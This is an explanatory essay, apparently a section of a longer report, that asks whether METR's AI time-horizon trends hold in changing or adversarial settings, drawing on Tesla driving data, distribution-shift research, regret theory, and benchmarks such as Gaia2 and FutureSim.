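The exception is Tesla's driver-assistance software. Traffic lights change and rain starts regardless of what the car does, and other road users respond to its moves. METR took its data from a website that combines driver surveys with records from two tracking apps. It dropped software versions with few miles in either city or highway driving and weighted the two equally, so that a shift towards easy highway miles wouldn't look like progress.

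The resulting horizon doubled only about every 20 months, but METR saw no sign of it levelling off. The series therefore seems to show a growth gap, the only clear one in the study.

It is hard to attribute the gap to other road users, because driving differs from software work in many other ways too. Comparing the same driving software on a closed track and on open roads would help isolate their effect, but the study doesn't include such a comparison.

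Drivers' choices about where to use the software may also distort the slope. Drivers who come to trust newer versions may start using them in heavier traffic and worse weather. The distance between disengagements would then grow more slowly than the software's skill, and some of the apparent growth gap would come from this change in drivers' habits. If drivers were equally selective throughout, every horizon would be too long by the same factor and the doubling time would still be right.

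Another weakness is that Tesla's software probably wasn't the best available, whereas METR's main trend follows the best models. METR thinks that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is far ahead, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data. It has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, a figure that METR finds hard to interpret. Even a thousand miles would mean 33 hours of driving between interventions at METR's assumed city speed of 30 miles per hour, or a 50% horizon of about 23 hours. That claim isn't enough to calculate a growth rate, but it is a reason not to treat one company's progress as the pace of the whole field.

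An hour of driving also differs from an hour-long programming task because it is closer to sixty one-minute drives in a row, which METR would ordinarily count as a short task done many times. The driving horizon therefore measures reliability at fairly easy work. The closest equivalent in METR's suite is occasional failures on trivial tasks, and the logistic curve describes those failures badly.

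Other drivers are also less adversarial than fraudsters or business rivals. They react to the car from moment to moment, but they mostly want to avoid a collision, and few of them study its software for weaknesses. If the changing environment does cause the growth gap, the gap could be larger in settings with real opponents.

Chess shows that opponents don't always hold machines back. METR notes that chess engines became superhuman in 1997 and cites Tamay Besiroglu's observation that their time horizons are plausibly years long, even though a chess opponent punishes every mistake. But the rules of chess never change, and an engine can play any number of practice games and learn each result immediately, while most work among other people offers neither advantage.

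### Judgment without quick feedback

By late 2026, the clearest weakness METR's results showed in models was in judgment. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included AI research tasks with results that are hard to check. Newsroom America, summarising coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

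The models had improved at designing tests, though. METR placed newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than "useful", or the two findings would conflict. Two verbal grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, so they can't show whether models are only behind on these tasks or also improving more slowly. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

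METR's tests of individual models show a similar split. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritize. METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up from Claude Fable 5.1, specifically "on verifiable tasks".

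The most likely explanation is how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a program can check success quickly and easily, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Another measure, which tests models without external tools, showed no acceleration, but there was too little earlier data to rule it out.

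When feedback is slow or missing, as when the environment changes, an agent can follow a wrong plan for hours without any sign that it is wrong. A researcher who has picked a poor question may not find out for months, and a buyer using last week's price list may not find out until the invoice arrives. An agent trained on tasks with prompt, reliable checks has had little practice at doubting itself in either situation.

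But the remedies differ, because a philosophical argument stays the same while a model considers it. More thought, a second opinion or a better-trained judge can all help, and researchers can take their time collecting expert ratings to train on later. In a changing environment, extra thinking time can do harm because the facts may change in the meantime, and last year's ratings may describe conditions that no longer exist. What was true a moment ago can stop being true even when feedback is plentiful, as when a driver learns within a second or two that another car has braked.

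The November results are therefore indirect evidence about how well agents handle change. They show that skill on checkable tasks carries over only partly to work that differs in the quality of its feedback. It could carry over better or worse to tasks that change.

### What the parallel trends are worth

The case for the trend carrying over is that all of METR's checks on somewhat more realistic software work gave similar results. Models succeeded less often on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. Horizons grew even faster on a benchmark of real bug reports from public software projects than on METR's suite, although METR attributes some of this to human times that were too short for the easiest problems. On five real issues from METR's own code, three models did about as well as the times of outside contractors would predict. If realism of any kind stalled progress, at least one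 of these results should have looked different.

One objection is that all three checks used tasks that don't change. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark's design makes it unfit to serve as a bellwether of AI progress. Kwa and colleagues themselves wrote that the differences between their tasks and real ones "cast doubt" on whether the rapid improvement will generalise. That doubt is well founded for tasks that change or involve opponents. The messiness result is good evidence that agents perform at a lower level on vague, unforgiving or unfamiliar software tasks, but almost no evidence about changing settings. Self-driving is the only series from such a setting, and it points towards slower growth, but there are too many other possible explanations to settle the question.

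The forecast depends heavily on whether the gap is in the starting horizon or in the doubling time. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues started from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. Reaching a one-month horizon would then take eight doublings, or about 4.8 years from o1's release. Halving the starting horizon delays that date by only 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by another 4.8. If the horizon doubled every 20 months, as it did for Tesla's software, the eight doublings would take more than 13 years.

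## What does research on distribution shift predict?

Too few of METR's tasks change to show whether the trends hold in changing environments, but machine-learning researchers have long studied a related problem called *distribution shift*, in which a system meets cases that differ from the ones it was trained or tested on. They usually ask whether models that do better on the old cases also do better on the new ones, and by how much. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which label one picture at a time and take no actions, so it applies only indirectly to agents.

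### A lower line with nearly the same slope

By 2019, researchers had competed for almost a decade on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and their models might have adapted to its particular test pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to pick the ones that matched each label. They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories.

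Every model did worse on the new pictures. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. A more lenient measure accepts the right label anywhere in a model's top five guesses. On that measure, the best model fell from 96% to 90%, about what the best model of 2013 had scored on the old test, which amounts to a loss of roughly five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and the better models lost fewer percentage points. If the models had adapted too closely to the old test, the newest ones should have lost the most.

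Percentage points are a poor unit for this comparison, because a one-point drop means more near 100%. Falling from 98% to 97% gives a model half as many errors again, while falling from 60% to 59% adds only a fortieth. Recht and colleagues got a better fit with the *probit scale*, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If we plot each model's old accuracy on the horizontal axis and its new accuracy on the vertical one, both on this scale, the models fall close to a straight line:

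$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}}) + v$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts accuracies to the probit scale, $u$ is the slope and $v$ is the intercept. Converting some of the published accuracies shows how much the scale matters.

| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
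| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

The best CIFAR-10 model looks far more robust than the oldest when the loss of accuracy is measured in percentage points, but the two models lost the same amount in probits. Both lines have a slope very close to 1 and a negative intercept.

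Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that would produce such a line. Each picture has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the chance of a right answer is $\Phi(s - \tau)$. If skill is the logarithm of the time horizon and difficulty is the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, this is METR's curve with a slightly different S-shape. When skill rises steadily from year to year, as the logarithm of the horizon has, accuracy in probits rises steadily too.

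A slope of 1 with a negative intercept is then a level gap, since the new accuracy rises as fast as the old. A slope below 1 looks like a growth gap. If we converted the new accuracies into horizons in the usual way, a slope of $u$ would multiply the doubling time by $1/u$, so a slope of 0.7 would lengthen it from 131 days to 187. A line that flattens out indicates a ceiling.

In the skill-and-difficulty model, a slope below 1 also appears when the new test has a wider spread of difficulty, even if skill grows as fast as before. The 50% horizon would then keep its old doubling time, and only the steepness of the curve would change. Distinguishing this from slower skill growth requires results for individual tasks of known length, which an overall score doesn't provide.

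A drop the size of ImageNet's would be minor on METR's trend. Starting from 50% success, a loss of 0.36 probits leaves 36%, which on METR's average curve is equivalent to halving the horizon. With the horizon doubling every 131 days, that is about four months of progress rather than five years. But the size of such a drop isn't very informative, because it depends heavily on how the test images are chosen. When Recht and colleagues changed only how often online workers had to select a photograph for it to be included, average accuracy moved by 14 points. The straight line relating models' accuracy on the original and new test sets held under each of these changes.

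### How far the line extends

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models on shifts, including some harsher than a rebuilt copy of the same test. In the most relevant case, models identified how people use land from satellite photographs. They were trained on pictures from 2002 to 2013, then tested on pictures from 2016 to 2018 and scored on the region where they did worst. Accuracy on the earlier pictures accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on the later ones. On several of the shifts, training a model for longer, giving it more data or changing its settings changed both accuracies but rarely the relationship between them.

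The linear relationship between old and new accuracy did not hold for slides of breast tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. The relationship also did not hold for CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise added independently to each pixel, where accuracy on the original pictures explained 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy ones. It explained 93% when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the pictures.

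Miller and colleagues proved that a straight line should appear in a simplified case. The data form two overlapping clouds of points, one for each category. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by $\alpha$ and the clouds' width by $\gamma$, and it pushes the centres in a random direction. The slope on the probit plot is $\alpha/\gamma$ for classifiers that draw a straight boundary between the clouds. The random push makes little difference when the data have many dimensions, because it rarely points in a direction that affects the classification.

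The proof requires the direction of the push to be independent of the classifier. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, two models that were equally accurate on the old data can differ greatly in accuracy on the new data. Weather and market prices mostly meet the requirement, since they don't change to defeat a particular agent, but a fraudster who studies an agent's habits violates it. So the result most favourable to the trend applies to nonstationary settings but not to co-adapting ones.

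### When better models do worse

Accuracy on the new cases can even fall as accuracy on the old ones rises. This happens when a model relies on a shortcut, such as recognising an animal partly by its usual background, that works for the old cases but misleads on the new ones. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals on the breast-tissue slides and on four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed these reversals by comparing too narrow a selection of models. But they compared training methods, random starting points and training times, so their results are a reason for developers to be careful about picking the final version of a model by its benchmark score, but weaker evidence that next year's models will do worse than this year's.

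Averaging can also hide reversals. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality and tested them on X-rays from a different hospital system. Better models did better across the whole new set (correlation 0.86) but worse on a subset containing about three quarters of those X-rays (correlation −0.60). An algorithm searched for the subset with the worst correlation, so it isn't a typical sample, but the reversal also held for models that weren't used in the search and didn't appear in random subsets. On a dataset of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a reversal contained only 6% of the images.

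Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, go further and argue that the line is so common because most benchmarks leave out the shifts that break shortcuts. They recommend using data from natural upheavals such as a pandemic. Results on practical tasks give their argument some support. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected to solve real problems. On several of these, higher ImageNet accuracy brought no consistent improvement.

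A static task suite may also reward a shortcut. An agent that reads a file once and never checks it again saves time and loses nothing if the file can't change. If training on such tasks strengthens this habit, scores on the static suite could improve while performance in a changing environment gets worse. None of these studies tested that possibility, but the straight line can't be relied on under this kind of shift.

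### The passage of time

In most of these examples, the new cases come from another place or another collection. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark in which the new cases come from later years. Models are trained on data from earlier years, then tested on the later data without further training.

| Task | Training period, held-out cases | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Sex of a pupil from a yearbook photo | 98.0% | 79.5% |
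| Land use from a satellite photo | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Hospital readmission within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (a ranking score, not accuracy) | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news story from its headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Field of a research paper from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% |

The average loss in the table, 11.5 points, overstates how much performance usually drops over time, because Yao and colleagues picked datasets on which it dropped substantially. A more informative result is that none of the 13 training methods they tried, including several designed for shifting data, was consistently more robust than ordinary training. The loss also did not always grow with time. For example, Yearbook models did better on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

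Wild-Time shows that a frozen model can go out of date, but not whether better models go out of date more slowly. Testing that would require plotting accuracy on later data against accuracy on earlier data for many generations of models, as Miller and colleagues did with satellite photographs. The nearly straight line they found is the best evidence that progress carries over to later years, but it comes from only one task.

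Unlike these classifiers, an agent can look up today's price or read a new regulation before acting. Old training data therefore matters less than whether the agent checks for current information.

### Language models and agents

Recent results for language models are less orderly than the ImageNet line. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained open models of up to 32 billion parameters to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other versions of the task. The largest OPT model scored 86% on one version and 50%, no better than guessing, on another. They then removed the part of each score that familiar-task accuracy could predict and compared what remained. A model that did unexpectedly well on one shifted test was as likely to do unexpectedly badly on another as unexpectedly well, and which happened depended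 on the model and the pair of tests. Passing one robustness test is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass another. But the method subtracts general skill before making the comparison, so the result isn't evidence against general skill carrying over.

Several studies from 2026 find that what agents learn from training on fixed tasks transfers in part to new conditions. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed the users' requests, the available tools, the feedback from those tools and the subject area. Agents performed worse after these changes, whether they had learned from worked examples or through reinforcement learning. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports on agents trained in one environment and tested in others with different actions and background knowledge. Most did better in the new environments than they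 had before training, but they gained much less than in the training environment, and a few did worse.

Partial transfer of this kind suggests that performance improves more slowly in environments outside the training set. If each round of training adds ten points in the training environments and four points in others, the gap widens by six points each round. This prediction assumes that companies keep training on a narrow range of environments. If a company trains on thousands of varied environments, there may be few left that differ much from those in its training set.

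Agent rankings also transfer poorly. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which the correlation between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) also describes a 2025 contest in which teams' public scores correlated fairly well with their hidden scores for planning (0.69) but not for carrying out plans (−0.13). The second result covers only 13 teams, so the true correlation could lie anywhere in a wide range. Rankings within a single year are also a severe test, because small differences between tests can reorder competitors who are about equally good, even if all of them would beat the agents of two years earlier.

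A forecaster needs comparisons across release dates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes some for properties such as consistency between repeated runs and robustness to reworded instructions, which improved more slowly than accuracy. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and almost absent on GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant. Rewording an instruction is a much smaller disturbance than changing the facts, so slow progress in handling it is a bad sign for harder cases. But reliability scores and time horizons have different units, so the lag doesn't convert into a doubling time.

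### Shifts that the system causes

In all the work discussed so far, the model had no effect on the new cases it faced. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies models that alter the data they will later face. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Formally, the distribution of the data, $D(\theta)$, depends on the parameters $\theta$ of the model in use.

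The natural response is to retrain on the new data, but the new model changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles down if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the furthest the data can move for each unit of change in the model. For the training objective, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error curves upward around the best parameters, and $\beta$ measures how strongly a change in the data or the parameters alters the direction of training. If the condition does not hold, retraining may never settle.

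For example, an app might forecast the delay on a road. Drivers who see a long delay take another route, so a higher forecast makes the real delay shorter. Each week the app uses the delay it just observed as its new forecast. With the usual squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is that $\varepsilon$ is below 1. The real delay is 30 minutes minus 0.5 times the forecast if drivers respond weakly, and 44 minutes minus 1.2 times the forecast if they respond strongly. In both cases a forecast of 20 minutes would come true.

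| Forecast in minutes | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak response ($\varepsilon$ = 0.5) | 25 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 19.4 | 20.3 | 19.8 |
| Strong response ($\varepsilon$ = 1.2) | 25 | 14 | 27.2 | 11.4 | 30.4 | 7.6 |

Each week, the error halves under the weak response but grows by a fifth under the strong one, even though the app does the same thing each time and always learns from the latest data.

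The theorem doesn't strictly cover large neural networks, because their training objectives lack the simple bowl shape it assumes, but its lesson about scale is still useful. One agent haggling over one car has almost no effect on the market, so $\varepsilon$ is close to zero. If millions of buyers use copies of the same agent, sellers have good reason to learn its habits. A small trial could therefore miss a problem that appears only when the agent is widely used. Predictions can also settle down while outcomes stay bad, as when the bank's predictions become stable and accurate because its own interest rates keep causing the defaults.

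*Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2016) studies the case in which people change their data on purpose. An institution announces a rule for accepting applicants, and each applicant then alters their record if acceptance is worth more than the cost of the change. If a lender requires a score of 60 and anyone can easily add ten points, applicants with a true score of 50 will get through. The lender can raise the requirement to 70, but then qualified applicants with a true score of 65 have to inflate their records too. The paper shows how to compute a nearly optimal rule for certain kinds of cost. The rule anticipates how applicants will respond, so the lender must know roughly what it costs them to alter their records. The lender can't learn this from a model's score on records that nobody has yet had reason to alter.

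### Regret: how much a learner can hope to recover

The theory of repeated decisions gives limits on how well any learner can keep up with change. Its central quantity is *regret*, the reward some comparison strategy would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. If total regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, average regret per round shrinks towards zero, from on the order of 0.1 after 100 rounds to 0.01 after 10,000. If total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the average does not shrink and the learner never catches up with the comparison strategy.

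How fast regret grows depends on how much the surroundings change, because each change makes some of the learner's experience obsolete. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, derive a bound for games in which the learner can't see the opponent's moves, only their effects. Over $K$ episodes, regret is at most of the order of

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{K} + (CK)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LK}\right\}$$

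where $L$ is the number of times the opponent switches policy and $C$ measures how much its policies vary. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss over 10,000 episodes is about 0.01 against an opponent that never changes and 0.05 against one that switches 25 times. Even if the opponent's policy varies as much as possible, the loss is only about 0.06.

That last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the benchmark gets easier to meet as the opponent becomes more varied. The benchmark is the result the learner could have guaranteed itself if, in every situation, the opponent had picked the most damaging of the policies it actually used. A stricter benchmark is the best response to each policy in turn. Liu and colleagues note that regret against this stricter benchmark grows in proportion to $K$ in the worst case, so no learner is guaranteed to keep up with every change.

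When a learner faces an opponent it can't see, the difficulty of a task can grow exponentially with the task's length. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 proof about worst-case regret, which is the learner's total shortfall against the best fixed strategy. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, this regret is of the order of $\sqrt{2^H K}$ until it reaches its maximum. Each added step therefore doubles the number of episodes needed to keep the average shortfall per episode the same. With 20 steps, getting that average down to 0.1 would take about 100 million episodes. The proof uses games built to be as hard as possible.

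Even the comparison with the best fixed strategy, known as external regret, is misleading when opponents adapt. Suppose a shop's rival always copies the price the shop charged the week before. Each earns $1,000 a week if both charge a low price and $3,000 if both charge a high price. A shop that charges the high price alone earns nothing. A shop that always charges the low price has no external regret, because a high price would have earned nothing against the rival's actual prices. But the rival charged low prices only because it was copying the shop. If the shop had always charged the high price, the rival would have followed, and the shop would have earned $2,000 more almost every week.

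*Policy regret* measures that loss by comparing the learner with the best fixed policy, under the responses that policy would have provoked. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, proves that a learner can keep policy regret on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes and that no method can improve on that rate. The method uses one policy for a long stretch so that the opponent's response has time to settle, but drops it early if the data contradict the learner's model of the game.

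The guarantee holds only if the opponent remembers a limited number of past episodes, or has a memory that fades quickly, and responds to small changes in the learner's policy with small changes in its own. The learner's observations must also reveal enough about the hidden state of the game. No learner can make average policy regret vanish against an opponent with unlimited memory. If a rival shop retaliates permanently after a single low price, one early experiment reduces the learner's profits for ever, and the learner can't discover this without running the experiment.

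Regret bounds are expressed in rounds of experience and METR's trend in months between models, so the theory doesn't predict a doubling time. It does suggest which opponents would produce a ceiling. A capable agent could catch up when dealing with customers who have short memories and steady habits. An attacker who records every defence and changes tactics abruptly meets neither of Arora's conditions, and better performance on static tasks may not help against such an attacker.

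### Change in the middle of a task

The predictions therefore depend on what causes the change. If later cases differ from the test suite for reasons unrelated to the agent, the best guess is a level gap with the trend otherwise intact. If the change breaks a shortcut that raises scores on static tasks, a growth gap or even a reversal is possible. If other people respond to the agent, the outcome depends on how strongly they respond and how much they remember, which scores on a static suite don't measure.

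None of this research covers facts that change partway through a task. An image stays the same while a model classifies it, and Wild-Time's shifts occur between training and testing. In Perdomo and colleagues' work, the data change in response to each new model, not to the steps of a single task. Even in the games that Liu and colleagues analyse, neither player may change policy during an episode. The result of the earlier hazard-rate illustration depended entirely on the share of such changes that an agent handles badly, and distribution-shift research doesn't estimate that share.

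Neuroscience gives one reason to expect AI agents to struggle when their environment changes. Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe (2025), in *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments*, describe experiments in which researchers change the rule for earning a reward without telling the animal. Animals often work out the new rule within a few trials. They also keep trying other options while the old rule holds, which is sensible when rules occasionally change. Language models are usually deployed with fixed parameters, so during a task they can adapt only by using the information in their context. Durstewitz and colleagues argue that this ability depends on what the training data contained, and in 2025 they judged that small animals still adapted more flexibly than the best AI systems.

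They did not measure whether the difference was shrinking. Simulations that change during the task can measure this. In one discouraging early example, *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), most agents running a simulated company failed to build up cash before a downturn.

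## How do agents fare when the world changes during the task?

Many benchmarks described as "live" don't test how agents handle changes during a task. LiveBench, a set of questions for language models, and SWE-rebench, a set of programming tasks, regularly add new items so that models can't have learned the answers in training. But each item stays the same while a model works on it. Forecasting benchmarks can have the same limitation. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) lists two, ForecastBench and ProphetArena, in which the model makes a single forecast per question and never revises it.

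In the tests relevant to the trend, something that affects the task happens while the agent is working. Researchers have built such tests from a simulated phone, a replay of the news and a simulated business, and have also run agents in real markets and on real websites. None of these tests has both a static version for comparison and results for several generations of models, though ideally each would.

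### A phone that doesn't wait

Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, gives an agent a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a cab service. Messages arrive whether or not the agent does anything. The clock also runs while the model is thinking, so an agent can fail by being slow. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) sorts the benchmark's 1,120 scenarios by the main ability each one tests.

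The Execution and Search scenarios are close to static. One asks the agent to add a year to the age of every contact who is 24 or younger. In an Adaptability scenario, the agent arranges to view a property with a friend and has to update the calendar if she replies suggesting another time. In a Time scenario, the agent asks colleagues who is ordering the cab and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The Noise scenarios add random tool failures and irrelevant events such as spam. The table shows completion rates for some of the models.

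| Model | Execution | Search | Adaptability | Noise | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 17.5 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 24.0 | 18.8 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 17.5 | 20.4 | 7.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 38.1 | 27.7 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 31.9 | 26.2 | 19.2 | 13.1 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5, low | 52.7 | 64.2 | 30.2 | 28.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5, high | 69.2 | 79.6 | 40.4 | 35.4 | 0.0 |

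Models that rank high on Execution also tend to rank high on Adaptability, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two rankings across all 14 models and settings that Froger and colleagues tested. On the probit scale used for image classifiers, the scores lie close to a straight line with a slope of 0.88 (95% interval roughly 0.74 to 1.03). This is compatible with a pure level gap but leaves room for a modest growth gap. A model that completed half of the Execution scenarios would complete about 29% of the Adaptability ones. On METR's average curve, that drop is equivalent to making the tasks 2.8 times as long, or to losing a little over six months of progress at a 131-day doubling time.

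The comparison has weaknesses. The Adaptability scenarios are different tasks, so they may be harder for reasons unrelated to change. Several of the 14 points are the same model at different settings, and the models date from a short period. OpenAI released GPT-4o and GPT-5 15 months apart, and between them the log-odds of success rose about three quarters as much on Adaptability as on Execution. However, a single pair of models is weak evidence that progress on Adaptability is slower.

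The ranking of models by Time score has a correlation of only 0.34 with their ranking by Execution score. The more GPT-5 thinks, the better it does at Execution and the worse it does at Time. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock during thinking, GPT-5's score at its highest setting rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slow thinking therefore accounts for about a third of GPT-5's failures at that setting, and the model failed the remaining scenarios even with the clock stopped. Some scenarios also need two actions at almost the same time, which the test's software for running agents couldn't fully support.

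As noted earlier, agents gain from working faster than people, but companies have improved their models partly by letting them think for longer, which uses up that advantage. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came first on a broad index of model ability, but averaged 45 minutes per task and took more than four minutes to begin its answer. At that setting, the three minutes for ordering the cab would be over before the model began to answer. Users can choose a faster model or a lower setting, but then they give up some of the skill that the static score measured.

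Froger and colleagues report that an average human annotator can solve every scenario. People were slower than all the models, partly because of the interface they had to use. Published Gaia2 results only cover models up to 2025, and Froger and colleagues expect later models, trained on tasks of this kind, to close the gap eventually.

### Three months of news

FutureSim replays real events. The agent starts on December 24, 2025 with an archive of about 7 million news articles and 330 questions about the following three months, such as who will become Nepal's next prime minister. Each simulated day adds new articles, for a total of 244,000 over 88 days. The agent searches them, revises any forecasts it wants to change, and moves on to the next day. When a question resolves, the agent sees the right answer and its score.

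FutureSim uses the replay method suggested earlier for nonstationary tasks, except that each day ends only when the agent chooses to end it. Agents therefore lose no simulated time by thinking longer, and GPT 5.5 did better when it thought more, up to the second-highest setting.

One of the two measures is the percentage of questions on which the agent's favourite answer is right. The other, a version of the Brier score, also rewards well-judged probabilities:

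$$\text{score} = 1 - \sum_{o}\big(p(o) - \mathbf{1}[o = y]\big)^2$$

Here $p(o)$ is the probability the agent gives to outcome $o$, and the bracket equals 1 for the true outcome $y$ and 0 for the others. Suppose an agent gives the Seattle Seahawks a 55% chance of winning the Super Bowl, the Chiefs 25% and the 49ers 10%. If Seattle wins, the agent scores 1 − 0.45² − 0.25² − 0.10², or about 0.73. An agent that makes no forecast scores 0, and one that is completely confident in a wrong answer scores −1.

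GPT 5.5 did best, with 25% of its favourite answers right at the end. The open-weight models ended below zero when they ran in their usual software, so they would have scored higher by staying silent. The low accuracy is partly by design, because Goel and colleagues removed questions that models could already answer confidently from old news. It is more informative to compare GPT 5.5 with itself:

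| What GPT 5.5 could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the articles available on the first day | 17.9% |
| New articles day by day, revising earlier forecasts | 24.8% |
| All articles up to the day before the answer, starting fresh on each question | 31.2% |

The new articles could add up to 13.3 percentage points, and the agent gained 6.9, about half of that, by following events as they happened. It may have fallen short partly because it had to keep track of hundreds of questions, while the model in the last row handled one at a time.

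The rest seems to come from agents sticking to their earlier views. Goel and colleagues started every agent with the same poor forecasts, made by the weakest model, Qwen3.6 Plus. No agent brought its score back up to zero by the end of the simulation, even though the agents could see that their resolved forecasts were scoring badly. Models also came to treat their own earlier notes as established facts, and then made overconfident mistakes.

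That experiment also gives some reason to doubt that better models are better at revising. From the same starting point, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, even though GPT 5.5 was far ahead in the ordinary runs. Much of its lead must come from making better forecasts on the first day. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus improved less, so revising is still somewhat related to general skill. The experiment covered only five models of about the same age, which isn't enough to calculate how quickly models are getting better at revising.

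The software around the model also made a large difference. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then skipped through the remaining days without looking at the news, until the researchers instructed them to update their forecasts. With better memory tools and a suggested daily routine, the open-weight models' scores rose above zero. A later model could therefore look much better at handling change because its developer supplied a better routine.

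FutureSim has no human score for the whole question set. On a few questions that also had betting markets on Polymarket, GPT 5.5 was sometimes ahead of the market, as on the Super Bowl, and sometimes far behind, as on the Grammy awards. On the Nepalese election, it revised its forecasts shortly after the market did, partly because its archive contained no social media posts.

### Real websites and real markets

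Real websites rarely change in important ways during a task, which limits their use for testing how agents handle change. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of website tasks expired within a year. At that rate, the chance that a task expires during a one-hour attempt is about 1 in 70,000. Prices and stock levels change much more often, but most changes that break a website task happen between tests. *TimeWarp* (2026) argues that measuring agents' robustness to these changes would require repeating the same experiments over long periods, and that the right answers may change in the meantime.

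Live tests can still help check whether scores from simulated websites carry over to real ones. *WebChoreArena* (2025) compares three models on tedious chores on simulated websites and on 70 similar chores on live sites.

| Chores completed | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On simulated sites | 3.4% | 36.8% | 48.3% |
| On real sites | 5.7% | 24.3% | 31.4% |

The models ranked in the same order, but the stronger ones lost about a third of their score. Measured in probits, the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was only about 0.6 times as large on real sites, which would suggest slower progress there. But this estimate depends heavily on GPT-4o's score of 5.7%, which represents only four successes. With two successes, the ratio would be about 0.8.

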